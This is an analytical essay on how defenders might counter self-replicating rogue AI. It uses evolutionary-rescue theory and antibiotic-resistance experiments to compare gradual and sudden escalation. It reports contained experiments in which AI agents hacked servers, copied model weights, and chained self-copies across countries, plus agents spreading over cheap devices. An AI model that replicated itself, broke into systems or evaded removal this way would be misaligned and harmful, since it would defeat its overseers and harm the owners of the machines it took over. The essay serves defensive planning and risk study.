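# Gradual countermeasures against self-replicating rogue AI: stepping-stone adaptation and the limits of overwhelming early action

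## Self-replicating rogue AI and the measures defenders can take

Self-replicating rogue AI is a possible future kind of AI system that copies itself from computer to computer while nobody with the right to stop it can do so. There is no known self-sustaining population of such systems, in which each copy, on average, starts at least one more before something removes it. The evidence that one could arise comes from contained experiments, most of them from 2026, in which AI models carried out the steps of replication against easy targets. If one did arise, defenders would have to decide whether to tighten their measures gradually or to prepare and then use everything at once. Population biology gives some reason to think the choice would matter.

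A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of any developer, owner or operator entitled to stop it, however it came to do so. A criminal might have launched it, or it might have left its developer's servers unprompted. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) discusses both routes and considers the second harder, since the system would first have to smuggle out or recreate its own weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

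A copy is one running instance that can help start others. It needs the weights, a program to run them, and a harness, which is the software that lets a model issue commands and read the results. A stored copy is a set of saved weights that is not running. It does nothing by itself, but anyone who starts it again undoes the work of removing the running copies. A lineage is a copy together with its descendants, which inherit its weights, code, instructions or notes. Descendants need not inherit the weights. The Alignment Forum essay *Personality Self-Replicators* considers AI agents that could spread without copying model weights, which are bulky and hard to steal.

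### Monthly steps or a single blow

Suppose a thousand copies of a rogue AI are running on a mix of hijacked and rented servers, and their number doubles every two weeks. Under graduated escalation, defenders tighten countermeasures in steps, each stronger than the last. In January they would cancel the stolen passwords the copies use, and in February they would repair the software flaw that let them in. In March cloud companies would suspend customers who cannot show who they are, and in April the police would seize any remaining machines. Under overwhelming escalation, defenders apply the strongest available measures at once to try to remove every copy. In this example, they would spend twelve weeks preparing and then take all four measures on one day.

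The monthly plan starts removing copies in January, whereas under the other plan the thousand copies have become 64,000 by the day of action. But the January measure leaves behind the copies that happen to have more than one way into their machines. By March most of the population may descend from these, and so already cope well with losing access when the March measure is applied. A stepping-stone adaptation is a change that helps against a weak measure and makes adaptation to a stronger one more likely. A single overwhelming action would give the copies no chance to develop such adaptations first, provided that the defenders can carry it out in time and nearly everywhere. The choice between the plans depends on which is likelier to end with no copies at all, and on how much each disrupts everybody else who uses the same computers.

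### The countermeasures

Both plans draw on the same stock of measures. In rough order of the disruption they cause to bystanders, from mild to extreme, they are:

- Revoking credentials. Providers and account holders cancel the passwords and access keys with which copies log in. This is quick and cheap, and useless against a copy that no longer needs the login.
- Patching. Owners repair the flaws through which copies enter, and replace weak passwords. Britain has gone further and banned easily guessable default passwords on internet-connected devices, a law that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cites as an example, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. Patching protects new machines and does not by itself clear the infected ones.
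- Checks on compute customers. Companies that rent out powerful processors verify who is renting them. Such checks do not touch hijacked machines.
- Detection. Defenders look for the traces of replication, such as very large file transfers, odd patterns of processor use and scanning of the network. Detection removes nothing, but every targeted measure after it depends on it.
- Takedown. Authorities and companies together seize or disable the machines, accounts or addresses that a malicious network depends on.
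- Network disconnection. This can be as small as one household. Anthropic suggests that internet providers warn customers with infected devices and then limit them to a short list of safe websites, which providers did to good effect against Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers that knocked large websites offline in 2016. At the other end it means cutting off a data centre or a whole region.
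- Physical destruction of the machines, or of the equipment that powers them. It ends the stored copies on those machines too, but none held anywhere else.

The measures are listed from mildest to most drastic, but the more drastic ones are not necessarily more effective. The mildest may be enough against an agent that depends on a model hosted by a company, because the agent stops when the company closes the account. Closing accounts would do little against a lineage that carries its own weights. If the weights are public, as those of many capable models are, the model can still be downloaded even after defenders destroy every infected machine.

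Speed also matters for every item on the list. In tests by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. By comparison, the median time for a company to detect an intrusion is 10 days, according to a 2024 figure they cite from the security firm Mandiant. They add that replication leaves traces, but that these are easy to overlook because large model transfers are routine in the AI industry.

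### What replication experiments have found

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center gave an early name, "autonomous replication and adaptation", to the ability to acquire resources, create copies and adapt to new challenges. Their team later became the evaluation organisation METR. Air and colleagues credit METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) with establishing agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

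Early evaluations tested the components of self-replication separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, extracting model weights, installing a model on other computers and keeping it there. They concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but managed many of the components. The UK AI Security Institute later ran seven leading models through the same tasks. The best of them were good at obtaining computing power but weak at installing a model on other computers and keeping it there. The institute cautioned that a model that passed every component might still fail to self-replicate.

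Palisade Research tested the whole process in May 2026 (Air and colleagues). In the main set-up, an AI agent ran on one simulated machine and could reach a second, which hosted a web application with a deliberate security flaw. The agent received a single prompt to break in, find login details and install a complete working model on the second machine, and no human intervened after that. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests. The results below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

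| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Gained full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
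| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 drew most of the attention, but it shows skill at installing a model on a captured machine, not at self-copying. Claude's weights are not public and the agent had no access to them, so it installed Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. All three Claude models broke in almost every time, which reflects the target's weak security more than the models' skill. The whole gain over nine months came from moving the weights and getting them to run.

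The Qwen rows are the relevant ones for self-replication proper. Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could go on to make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented server in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States, copied itself there and launched the new copy, which did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy there did the same to one in India. Each server had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working. This was a demonstration and did not measure a success rate. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step of a chain and 6% at the third.

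Low success rates like these would not by themselves stop a population from growing, because a copy that fails nine times in ten can try again elsewhere. But it needs a supply of targets, and the experiment made these easy to find and attack. The prompt named the target. Each application had a single flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. Every target also had a data-centre processor big enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, exploitable servers with such processors is probably the main obstacle in the real world, and they did not test it.

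On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman. They linked 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran one model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) across all of them. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine kinds of hardware.

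In a separate test of spread, the researchers built a network of eight emulated Android devices and started an agent on it, driven by GLM-5.2, a public model with 744 billion parameters. The agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Breaking in was trivial because the researchers had left a debugging port open on every device with no password. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers therefore treat the results as an upper bound, and quotes their verdict: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

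This test has the same gap as the 81% result. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a server elsewhere and installed a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each of them. No other public model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The models that fit on cheap devices cannot yet manage the spread reliably.

They would also be slow. Anthropic estimates that the 9-billion-parameter model, running at the speed of the TV boxes, would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host. It also calculated that a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a criminal network of more than two million devices at its peak, could run about 133,000 instances of the 26-billion-parameter model. Their combined output would match that of only about 40 data-centre processors. Tom's Hardware estimates that infecting that many devices would take 6,300 agent-years of work, and is not alarmed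 by the prospect.

Total labour is a poor measure for something that multiplies, though. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* mentions a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become 131,000 in just over seven weeks, assuming no attempt failed, no copy disappeared and vulnerable devices never ran short. In practice, none of those conditions would hold. Losses and a shortage of targets would limit growth, and defenders can influence both.

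### How near the threat is

Anthropic forecasts that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could become capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026. The estimate extends the past trend in an index of general AI capability, not a trend in replication itself. It leaves open whether such models would replicate fast enough to matter or would get past any real defences.

In the Otago Daily Times article *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" and says that running a small model on cheap TVs is not a security crisis. This seems right about the TV boxes, but it applies less to the Palisade chain, which ran on ordinary rented servers.

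Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to arrive but told Engadget that "self-replicating" is a misnomer for what Anthropic showed. A classic worm copies itself in full to every machine. Bailey expects an AI version to leave only a small program on most machines, controlled from elsewhere in the network. If so, seizing a million infected devices might remove very few full copies of the model, and defenders would need to find the machines that run it. Bailey thinks the new element is economic, because AI would take over the work that human programmers now do for each new type of device. He thinks the right response is still patching, isolation and good passwords.

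Others are closer to Anthropic's view. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have started to worry seriously around the summer of 2027, a little later than Anthropic's date. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thinks the likelihood is unknown, but more than zero and less than certain.

Real events so far do not settle the matter. In 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, OpenAI's through a previously unknown software flaw and Anthropic's because a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The developers were still running those models at the time. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations up to the end of 2025, although by its measure the ability had risen from 5% to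 60% in two years. In both the Palisade and the Anthropic tests, people gave the models the task.

Anthropic's researchers do not assume that defenders could eliminate a population of self-replicating rogue AIs once it existed. They recommend hardening systems against replicators, but also that people "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

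## Why gradual pressure can save a population that sudden pressure would destroy

If the copies that survive the January measure in the monthly plan multiply, the population recovers in a form that is harder to remove. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue, when a declining population survives because a better-adapted variant spreads before extinction. Conservationists hope for it in species threatened by climate change, while doctors try to prevent it in bacteria and tumours, where it is usually called drug resistance. *Evolutionary rescue* (Alexander, Martin and colleagues, 2014) mapped who cited whom and showed that the two fields had worked on the same problem for years with hardly a reference to each other.

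Defenders against rogue AI would be in the doctors' position. All the evidence on rescue comes from mathematical models and from living things, mostly microbes, so applying it to AI is an analogy. The analogy holds only if copies differ in heritable ways that affect how well they withstand a countermeasure. Unlike DNA, weights normally copy exactly, but the code, instructions and notes that accompany them can vary between lineages.

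### The chance of rescue

Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, treat the simplest case. Conditions worsen suddenly and stay bad, and a single genetic change is enough to cope with them. Fitness here means the average number of individuals that one individual contributes to the next generation. The calculation needs four quantities:

- N₀ is the size of the population when the pressure begins.
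- r is the rate of decline. Ordinary individuals have a fitness of 1 − r, so with r = 0.1 the population shrinks by a tenth each generation.
- s is the advantage of the better-adapted variant, whose fitness is about 1 − r + s. It can grow only if s is larger than r.
- u is the chance, per individual per generation, that such a variant arises.

Without rescue, the population starts at N₀ and shrinks by a fraction r each generation, to N₀(1 − r), then N₀(1 − r)², and so on until it is extinct. The total over all generations is N₀/r individuals. Each has a chance u of giving rise to the variant, so the expected number of variants before extinction is N₀u/r.

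Most of these variants die out. A variant starts as one individual, and an individual with 1.1 successors on average will quite often have none. Its lineage dies out only if the lineages of all its successors do. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for counts of independent random events) with mean W, the chance π that the lineage lasts satisfies π = 1 − exp(−Wπ), which Wahl and Campos (2023) solve numerically in *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes*. When W is only a little above 1, π is close to 2(W − 1), which is 2(s − r) for the variant here.

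The expected number of variants that arise and also last is therefore N₀u/r times 2(s − r). When there are many independent opportunities for something unlikely to happen, and the expected number of successes is λ, the chance of no success at all is exp(−λ). Rescue requires at least one success, so:

P(rescue) = 1 − exp[−2N₀u(s − r)/r]

*Modeling evolutionary rescue*, by Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, gives the same result in a more general form, 1 − exp(−λp), where λ is the number of potential rescuers from all sources and p is the chance that each one establishes itself.

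In one of Orr and Unckless's simulations, a population of 10,000 shrinks by a third of one per cent each generation, the variant has an advantage of 1%, and u is one in a million. With these values, about three variants should arise before extinction. Each has a 1.3% chance of lasting, so the chance of rescue is about 4%. In a population ten times as large, it would be about 33%, because the variant could arise in any of the extra individuals.

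The formula assumes that s − r is small, that conditions stay constant after the initial change, and that individuals do not compete. It also assumes a fixed u. Nobody knows what u would be for copies of an AI, and a copy that could deliberately work out a useful change would have no fixed u.

Not every variant has to arise after the pressure begins. Standing variation consists of the differences already present in a population before a countermeasure is applied. If a fraction p₀ of the population can already cope, then N₀p₀ individuals each have the same chance of founding a lasting lineage, and the two sources add up:

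P(rescue) = 1 − exp[−2N₀(s − r)(p₀ + u/r)]

Standing variation contributes more than new variants when p₀ is larger than u/r. Because r is the denominator, this threshold falls as the pressure gets harsher. A population that collapses in a few generations has little time to produce new variants, so its fate depends mostly on the ones it already had. HIV is an extreme case. Alexander and colleagues note that in an untreated patient, any given single-letter change in the virus's genome should arise many times a day, and one such change is often enough to resist a drug. Some of the virus is therefore likely to resist any single drug before treatment starts, however strong the dose.

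### Two benefits of gradual change

The formula describes a sudden change. A gradual change can help the population in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both raise the survival rate.

One benefit of gradual pressure is that more individuals stay alive for longer, and each is a chance for a useful variant to arise. *Adapt or perish* (Marrec and Bitbol, 2020) isolates this benefit in a model where adapting never takes more than one mutation. The model follows microbes in an environment that can support at most K of them. The fitness of the ordinary type falls along an S-shaped curve, f(t) = 1/(1 + (t/θ)ⁿ), which passes through one half at time θ. The fall is more abrupt when n is larger, and almost instantaneous when n is very large. Mutants keep a fitness of one half throughout in one version of the model, and gain fitness as the ordinary type loses it in another.

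A mutant's prospects depend on when it appears. Early on, it is less fit than the ordinary microbes and must compete with a full population of them, so it nearly always disappears. Later, it is the fitter type and its competitors are dying off, an effect biologists call competitive release. In Marrec and Bitbol's main simulations, a constant-fitness mutant that appears just before the last ordinary microbes die has about an 80% chance of taking over, but by then few ordinary microbes are left to produce one. Rescue requires a period when mutants already do well and ordinary microbes are still reproducing. Marrec and Bitbol find that when the environment deteriorates more slowly, rescue becomes possible for smaller populations and at lower mutation rates.

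Gradual change can also make intermediate variants useful. Suppose full resistance takes two changes, and individuals with only the first survive mild pressure but not the strongest. If the pressure starts mild, they flourish, and by the time it increases there may be thousands of them, each needing only one more change. The first change is then a stepping-stone adaptation.

Gradual pressure can save a population only if mutations that help at one level of stress also help at the next. Bell (2017), in *Evolutionary Rescue*, thinks they often do, since a mutation that protects against the current level is unlikely to be so specific that it does nothing against a slightly higher one. Partial protection may keep the population alive until a second mutation extends that protection. Bell noted in the review that nobody had yet worked through this process in a formal population-genetic model.

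The assumption that adapting to a weaker measure prepares a population for a stronger one is less safe for AI countermeasures than for doses of a single drug. A spare login gives a copy an advantage when providers cancel stolen passwords, and probably also when they suspend suspicious accounts, but not when the police remove the machine. Whether one measure prepares a population for another therefore depends on the specific measures, not only on their relative strength.

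### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic, and describe no real AI system. A population has 10,000 copies. A generation is roughly the time in which a copy either starts another or disappears. Full adaptation to the countermeasures takes two inheritable changes, and a copy has a chance of 1 in 10,000 per generation of making each. The second change can follow the first or come at the same moment, but cannot come before it. Fitness depends on the pressure as follows:

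| Type of copy | Fitness under half pressure | Fitness under full pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Intermediate (first change only) | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Fully adapted (both changes) | not needed | 1.1 |

Under graduated escalation, half pressure makes the originals decline by a tenth each generation, so r is 0.1. Before they are gone, 10 intermediates should arise (10,000 × 0.0001 / 0.1). Each has a fitness of 1.1 and so a chance of about 0.2 of founding a lasting lineage. The expected number of lasting lineages is 2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−2), or about 0.86.

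Suppose the intermediates then grow back to 10,000 before the defenders apply full pressure. Under that pressure, they decline with r = 0.3. About 3.3 fully adapted copies should arise before the intermediates die out, each again with a chance of 0.2, so the chance of rescue is 1 − exp(−0.67), or 0.49. The population survives both stages with probability 0.86 × 0.49 = 0.42.

Under full pressure from the start, the originals halve in every generation and should produce only two intermediates before they die out. The intermediates' lineages die out too, but each contains 3.3 copies on average, any of which could make the second change. This gives an expected 0.00067 fully adapted copies, and originals that make both changes at the same time add another 0.0002. Each fully adapted copy has a 0.2 chance of lasting, so the population survives about 2 times in 10,000.

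The two benefits of gradual change contribute very unequally to this gap. If one change had been enough to bring fitness to 1.1 under either pressure, the population would have survived 86% of the time under half pressure and 33% of the time under full pressure, a difference due entirely to the number of survivors. The full-pressure figure drops from 33% to 0.02% because full adaptation needs two changes and copies with only one cannot grow.

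The 0.2 is an approximation. Solving the exact equation for a fitness of 1.1 gives 0.18, which lowers the chance of survival from 0.42 to 0.37. A larger error makes the 0.42 too low, because it leaves out copies that make the second change while the intermediates are growing back, before the defenders apply full pressure. If fully adapted copies also have a fitness of 1.1 under half pressure, counting them raises survival from 0.42 to about 0.8. Much of the danger in going step by step comes from letting the population regrow between steps. If the defenders had applied full pressure when there were only 1,000 intermediates, the second-stage chance would have been 0.06 instead of 0.49, on the simple calculation.

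A 42% chance of survival leaves a 58% chance that the gradual plan removes every copy. Gradual pressure does badly here only in comparison with sudden pressure, which almost never fails. A small addition to the example is enough to make sudden pressure ineffective.

Suddenly applying full pressure is likely to fail if 20 of the original 10,000 copies are already fully adapted, perhaps because they happen to run on an unusual kind of machine with an unusual set-up. If each has a 0.2 chance of founding a lasting lineage under full pressure, all 20 fail with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, so the population survives 99% of the time. Even three such copies would give it a nearly even chance of surviving. The defenders might well not know that these copies exist, because they would have to examine about 1,400 copies picked at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

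The case for a single overwhelming blow depends heavily on the assumption that no existing copy can withstand it. If that is true, denying the population an intermediate stage in which to adapt is a huge advantage. But if a few copies can withstand it, the blow mainly removes all the others.

### Bacteria under a rising dose

Haley Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea of a two-step path in a 2013 *Nature* paper, *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate of environmental change*. They grew 1,255 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and exposed them to rifampicin, an antibiotic that attacks the enzyme bacteria use to read their genes. At regular intervals they moved a sample of each population into fresh liquid. All the populations started without the drug and ended at the same concentration, but the concentration rose at different rates. According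 to *Apply What You've Learned*, a Macmillan textbook exercise on the experiment, one group went to the maximum straight after the first transfer and stayed there, a second reached it halfway through, and a third reached it only at the end.

The faster the dose rose, the less often populations survived. Population numbers alone could have explained this, but the survivors' mutations gave a hint of another cause. Resistance to rifampicin usually comes from mutations in particular parts of one gene, *rpoB*. While the work was still under way, Gallie, a member of the team, reported that survivors of the moderate and gradual treatments had a wider variety of *rpoB* mutations than survivors of the rapid one.

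Survivors of the slower treatments often had more than one mutation in the genes known to protect against the drug. The researchers then used genetic engineering to separate the mutations and see what each did alone, according to the University of Washington. Some mutations helped at low concentrations but could not save a population at the highest. However, they made a lineage more likely to acquire the mutations that could. Benjamin Kerr, the senior author, described this as a two-step path that does not exist for bacteria exposed immediately to the high dose.

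This experiment matches the worked example more closely than any other on rescue. The engineered bacteria show directly that a change can be useful under weak pressure and useless by itself under strong pressure. The survival rates alone would be weaker evidence, because the gradual group reached the maximum dose only at the end and so had far less time to die out under it than the rapid group did.

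Unlike in the worked example, some of the suddenly treated populations in the experiment survived, through single mutations that gave protection at the full dose. The sudden jump prevented adaptation in two steps but not in one. For rogue AI, this would correspond to a single modification that defeats the whole package of countermeasures, and defenders could not remove that possibility by acting faster.

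Kerr also warned that unintended pressure can be a first step toward resistance. Waste from farms and factories contains very low concentrations of antibiotics, which may be preparing bacteria there to resist high doses later. Ordinary computer security could in principle have the same effect on a rogue AI. Copies would face expiring passwords, spam filters and routine patching long before anyone decided to act against them, so defenders may never face a population that has been under no pressure.

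Steps in space can have a similar effect to steps in time. In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (2016), Baym and colleagues let *E. coli* spread across a 120-centimetre plate divided into bands of increasing antibiotic concentration. The bacteria advanced from band to band as more resistant mutants arose. The most resistant mutants did not always lead the advance, because some got stuck behind less resistant lineages that had arrived first.

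### Large and varied populations under sudden pressure

The worked example also predicts that a population will survive sudden pressure if it has enough members or enough standing variation. Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) tested both conditions in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*. They gave *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a common laboratory bacterium, the antibiotic streptomycin in a single dose, with no gradual treatment for comparison.

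To test the effect of variation, they grew eight populations separately for 30 days, about 100 bacterial generations, and then pooled them. Half of the experimental populations started from this mixture and half from single cells taken from it. All grew for 24 hours before receiving the drug. Two days later, 60% to 80% of the varied populations had recovered, depending on the dose, compared with 40% of those started from one cell. Before treatment, the varied populations contained on average more than ten times as many resistant bacteria.

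To test the effect of population size, they used culture volumes of 0.2 and 1.5 millilitres. Three of 47 small populations survived, as did 25 of 48 large ones. These results allow a rough check on the formula. A 6% survival rate implies an average of about 0.07 successful variants in each small population. A population 7.5 times as large should then average 0.5 and survive about 39% of the time. The actual figure was 52%, which is reasonably close given that the prediction rests on only three surviving populations.

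Within the range the researchers tested, a stronger dose did not make a population noticeably less likely to survive. Once a dose was lethal to ordinary bacteria, the outcome depended on whether resistant ones were present. In the large cultures, every population was still shrinking on the second day, but those that would later recover were already shrinking more slowly, so a fall in numbers did not by itself show that the treatment was working. Defenders against a rogue AI who counted only the copies they had removed could miss a similar slowdown.

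### Where slower is not better for the population

Other experiments show that gradual exposure does not always help, and a few suggest it can hurt. In *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change*, Gonzalez and Bell (2013) kept hundreds of populations of two yeast species at various tolerable salt concentrations for about a hundred generations, then moved them all to a concentration that would have killed their ancestors. They expected a history of salt stress to make survival more likely, since mutations that help against some salt should also help against more. This was true of baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, but in its close relative *S. paradoxus*, populations that had lived with more salt survived less often.

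If the sign of the effect can change between two species of yeast, it can presumably change between two rogue AI populations, which makes it hard to predict how software would behave from how microbes do. Bell discusses a related uncertainty about populations that survive one kind of stress and then meet a different kind. Such a population might be better at adapting in general, for instance because it mutates faster, or it might equally have lost so many members and so much variation that the next stress destroys it. This may be the more relevant comparison, since most countermeasures against AI differ in kind and not only in strength, but theorists had barely explored it.

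The clearest case of sudden pressure producing faster adaptation comes from a virus that infects bacteria and grows best at 37 °C. In *Evolutionary Dynamics in the RNA Bacteriophage Qβ*, Somovilla, Manrubia and Lázaro (2019) grew it for 60 rounds at higher temperatures. Some lineages went straight to 43 °C, some spent 30 rounds at 40 °C first, and some were warmed by one degree every ten rounds. The first group adapted to 43 °C faster and ended up slightly fitter at that temperature than either of the others.

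Part of the explanation is that the suddenly exposed populations spent 60 rounds at 43 °C, compared with 30 and 10 for the others. More importantly, none of them was in danger of extinction, because the researchers had deliberately chosen a variant that could already reproduce at that temperature. In an earlier study, a different variant of the same virus had needed three steps of warming to avoid extinction. Sudden exposure thus gives a population more time to adapt to the full pressure if it can survive it, but kills the population if it can't. An "overwhelming" measure that a population survives could therefore speed up its adaptation.

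Variation also mattered here. Some of the lineages that went straight to 43 °C came from a virus stock that had already reproduced for 25 rounds, and others came from a stock that had reproduced for only two. Lineages from the older stock doubled their fitness in about 7 rounds, compared with about 18 for those from the younger stock.

Somovilla and colleagues found no uniform pattern in earlier experiments. Faster change caused more extinctions in some studies, populations that adapted under rapid change were fitter in others, and several studies found no difference in fitness or diversity attributable to the speed of change. *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes* compared several ways of raising the antibiotic dose for *E. coli*. In that experiment, the speed of change affected whether the bacteria survived more than how they adapted.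 Lineages whose dose kept rising by 50% or 100% at a time died out, but where resistance did evolve, the different regimes led to similar traits and mutations.

In theory, the speed at which pressure increases should also matter only in some cases. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, conclude from the models that new mutations can rescue a population only within a fairly narrow range of stress. Below that range the population survives without adapting, and above it the population dies before it can adapt. If the stress is outside the range at every stage, it makes no difference whether it comes all at once or in several steps. No one knows where the range would lie for copies of an AI.

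Gradual pressure can still destroy a population. In models where the best trait value moves steadily, the population lags behind it, and if the value moves too fast, the population falls so far behind that it can no longer replace itself. According to Bell, one influential estimate puts the fastest change that a population can withstand indefinitely at about a tenth of a standard deviation of the trait per generation. Because this limit is per generation, whether an escalation is gradual depends on how fast the population reproduces as well as on the time between measures. With a month between measures, survivors that double every two weeks can increase about fourfold, while survivors that double every three days can increase about a thousandfold. For the slower population, the monthly schedule may have almost the same effect as applying every measure at once, while the faster one has ample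 time to regrow.

Uecker and colleagues cite a 2024 model of populations living in separate patches, in which slower environmental change could cause an extinction that faster change would have avoided. This may be an exception to the general rule, and patchiness probably favours the population more often. Bell points out that individuals who have adapted to moderate stress in one place can move to places with more severe stress and survive there because they are already partly resistant. The same could happen if defenders launched an action everywhere on the same day, but some networks carried it out in full and others only halfway. Copies of the AI could adapt in the partly defended networks and then move to the others.

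## Why a measure of middling strength can be the worst choice

How hard defenders press on a population is a separate choice from how quickly they build up to that pressure. A doctor who gives the same dose throughout treatment still has to choose the dose. For most of a century, doctors were advised to choose a high one. Paul Ehrlich, a founder of drug treatment for infections, told them in 1913 to hit hard. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that "if you use penicillin, use enough". A high dose leaves ordinary microbes little time to produce resistant ones, and it kills the partly resistant ones that could serve as stepping stones.

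In 2011 Andrew Read, Troy Day and Silvie Huijben called this advice a curious orthodoxy. They objected that a drug strong enough to remove every ordinary microbe gives the greatest possible advantage to any microbe it cannot kill. Overwhelming escalation against rogue AI applies much the same advice to software, so the objection is worth considering, although all the evidence for and against it comes from models, microbes and mice.

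### The resistance hazard

Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, put both sides of the argument into one calculation. They hold the dose, c, constant throughout treatment and ask how likely a resistant strain is to multiply until it causes symptoms or spreads to other people. They focus on high-level resistance, where no dose a patient can tolerate does much to the strain, because if a tolerable dose could stop it, doctors would use that dose.

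The chance that resistance emerges has the same form as the chance of evolutionary rescue:

P(emergence) = 1 − exp[−H(c)], where H(c) = D(c) + S(c)

H is the resistance hazard. D is the part due to resistant microbes that arise during treatment:

D(c) = ∫ λ(t) π(t) dt, from the start of treatment to its end

Here λ(t) is the rate at which new resistant microbes appear at time t, and π(t) is the chance that one appearing then founds a lasting lineage. Their product is the rate of successful appearances, and the integral adds these up over the whole treatment. S is the part due to n resistant microbes that were there from the beginning:

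S(c) = −n ln(1 − π(0))

If each of the n copies independently has probability π(0) of founding a lasting lineage, the probability that they all fail is (1 − π(0))ⁿ = exp(−S), where S = −n ln(1 − π(0)).

A higher dose lowers λ, because fewer ordinary microbes remain to mutate and the survivors divide less, but it raises π through competitive release. Resistant microbes usually grow a little more slowly than ordinary ones. The ordinary microbes also suppress them by using up nutrients and provoking an immune response that attacks both. When the drug removes the ordinary microbes, it removes most of this suppression.

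The hazard peaks at an intermediate dose. Without any drug, resistant microbes appear now and then, but the ordinary ones crowd them out. A small dose weakens the ordinary ones and so increases the hazard. At an enormous dose, not even the resistant strain can multiply, so the hazard drops to zero. Day and Read do not prove that there is only one peak, but every model they tried had only one. They also count this inverted U among the best-supported findings in the experimental literature. Blanquart (2019), in *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance*, reviewed models of resistance within a single patient and reached the same conclusion about the intermediate dose.

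Doctors can only use doses within a feasible window, from the weakest that works to the strongest whose side effects are tolerable. On a curve with a single peak, the lowest point within this window is always at one of its ends. If the peak lies above the window, the weakest effective dose is best, and if it lies below, the strongest tolerable dose is best. If the peak is inside the window, either end could be best, and a dose somewhere between them is worst. In this model, a middling dose is therefore never the best choice, though it is not always the worst.

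In practice many patients probably get a middling dose. Doctors give more than the minimum to keep treatment from failing, and less than the maximum to avoid poisoning anyone. A group of governments and companies deciding how hard to act against a rogue AI could likewise settle on a measure of middling strength by compromising.

### A small change that reverses the answer

Day and Read illustrate the choice between the low and high ends of the dose range with a simulated infection that the immune system can eventually clear. Its two versions differ only in the drug concentration that halves the resistant strain's replication rate, which is 0.45 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The ordinary strain's rate is halved at 0.3 in both. At a concentration of 0.5, their formulas show the ordinary strain barely replicating. The resistant strain's replication rate falls from 1.18 to 0.22 in the first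 version, but only to 1.12 in the second.

They ran 5,000 simulations at each dose. The largest tolerable dose prevented resistance best in the first version, and the smallest effective dose did in the second. The strong dose still produced fewer resistant mutants in the second version, but those that appeared had no competition, and this outweighed their smaller number.

The answer also depends on what counts as failure. In the second version, strong treatment led to few but very large resistant outbreaks, while weak treatment led to more outbreaks, most of them too small to matter. An earlier model by Ankomah and Levin had supported high doses, which Day and Read attribute partly to its definition of emergence as the appearance of a single resistant microbe. *Bacterial Persistence Modulates the Speed, Magnitude, and Onset of Antibiotic Resistance Evolution* describes a similar trade-off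 in simulations and in experiments with 24 bacterial populations per treatment. More severe and frequent treatment risked leaving the surviving populations highly resistant.

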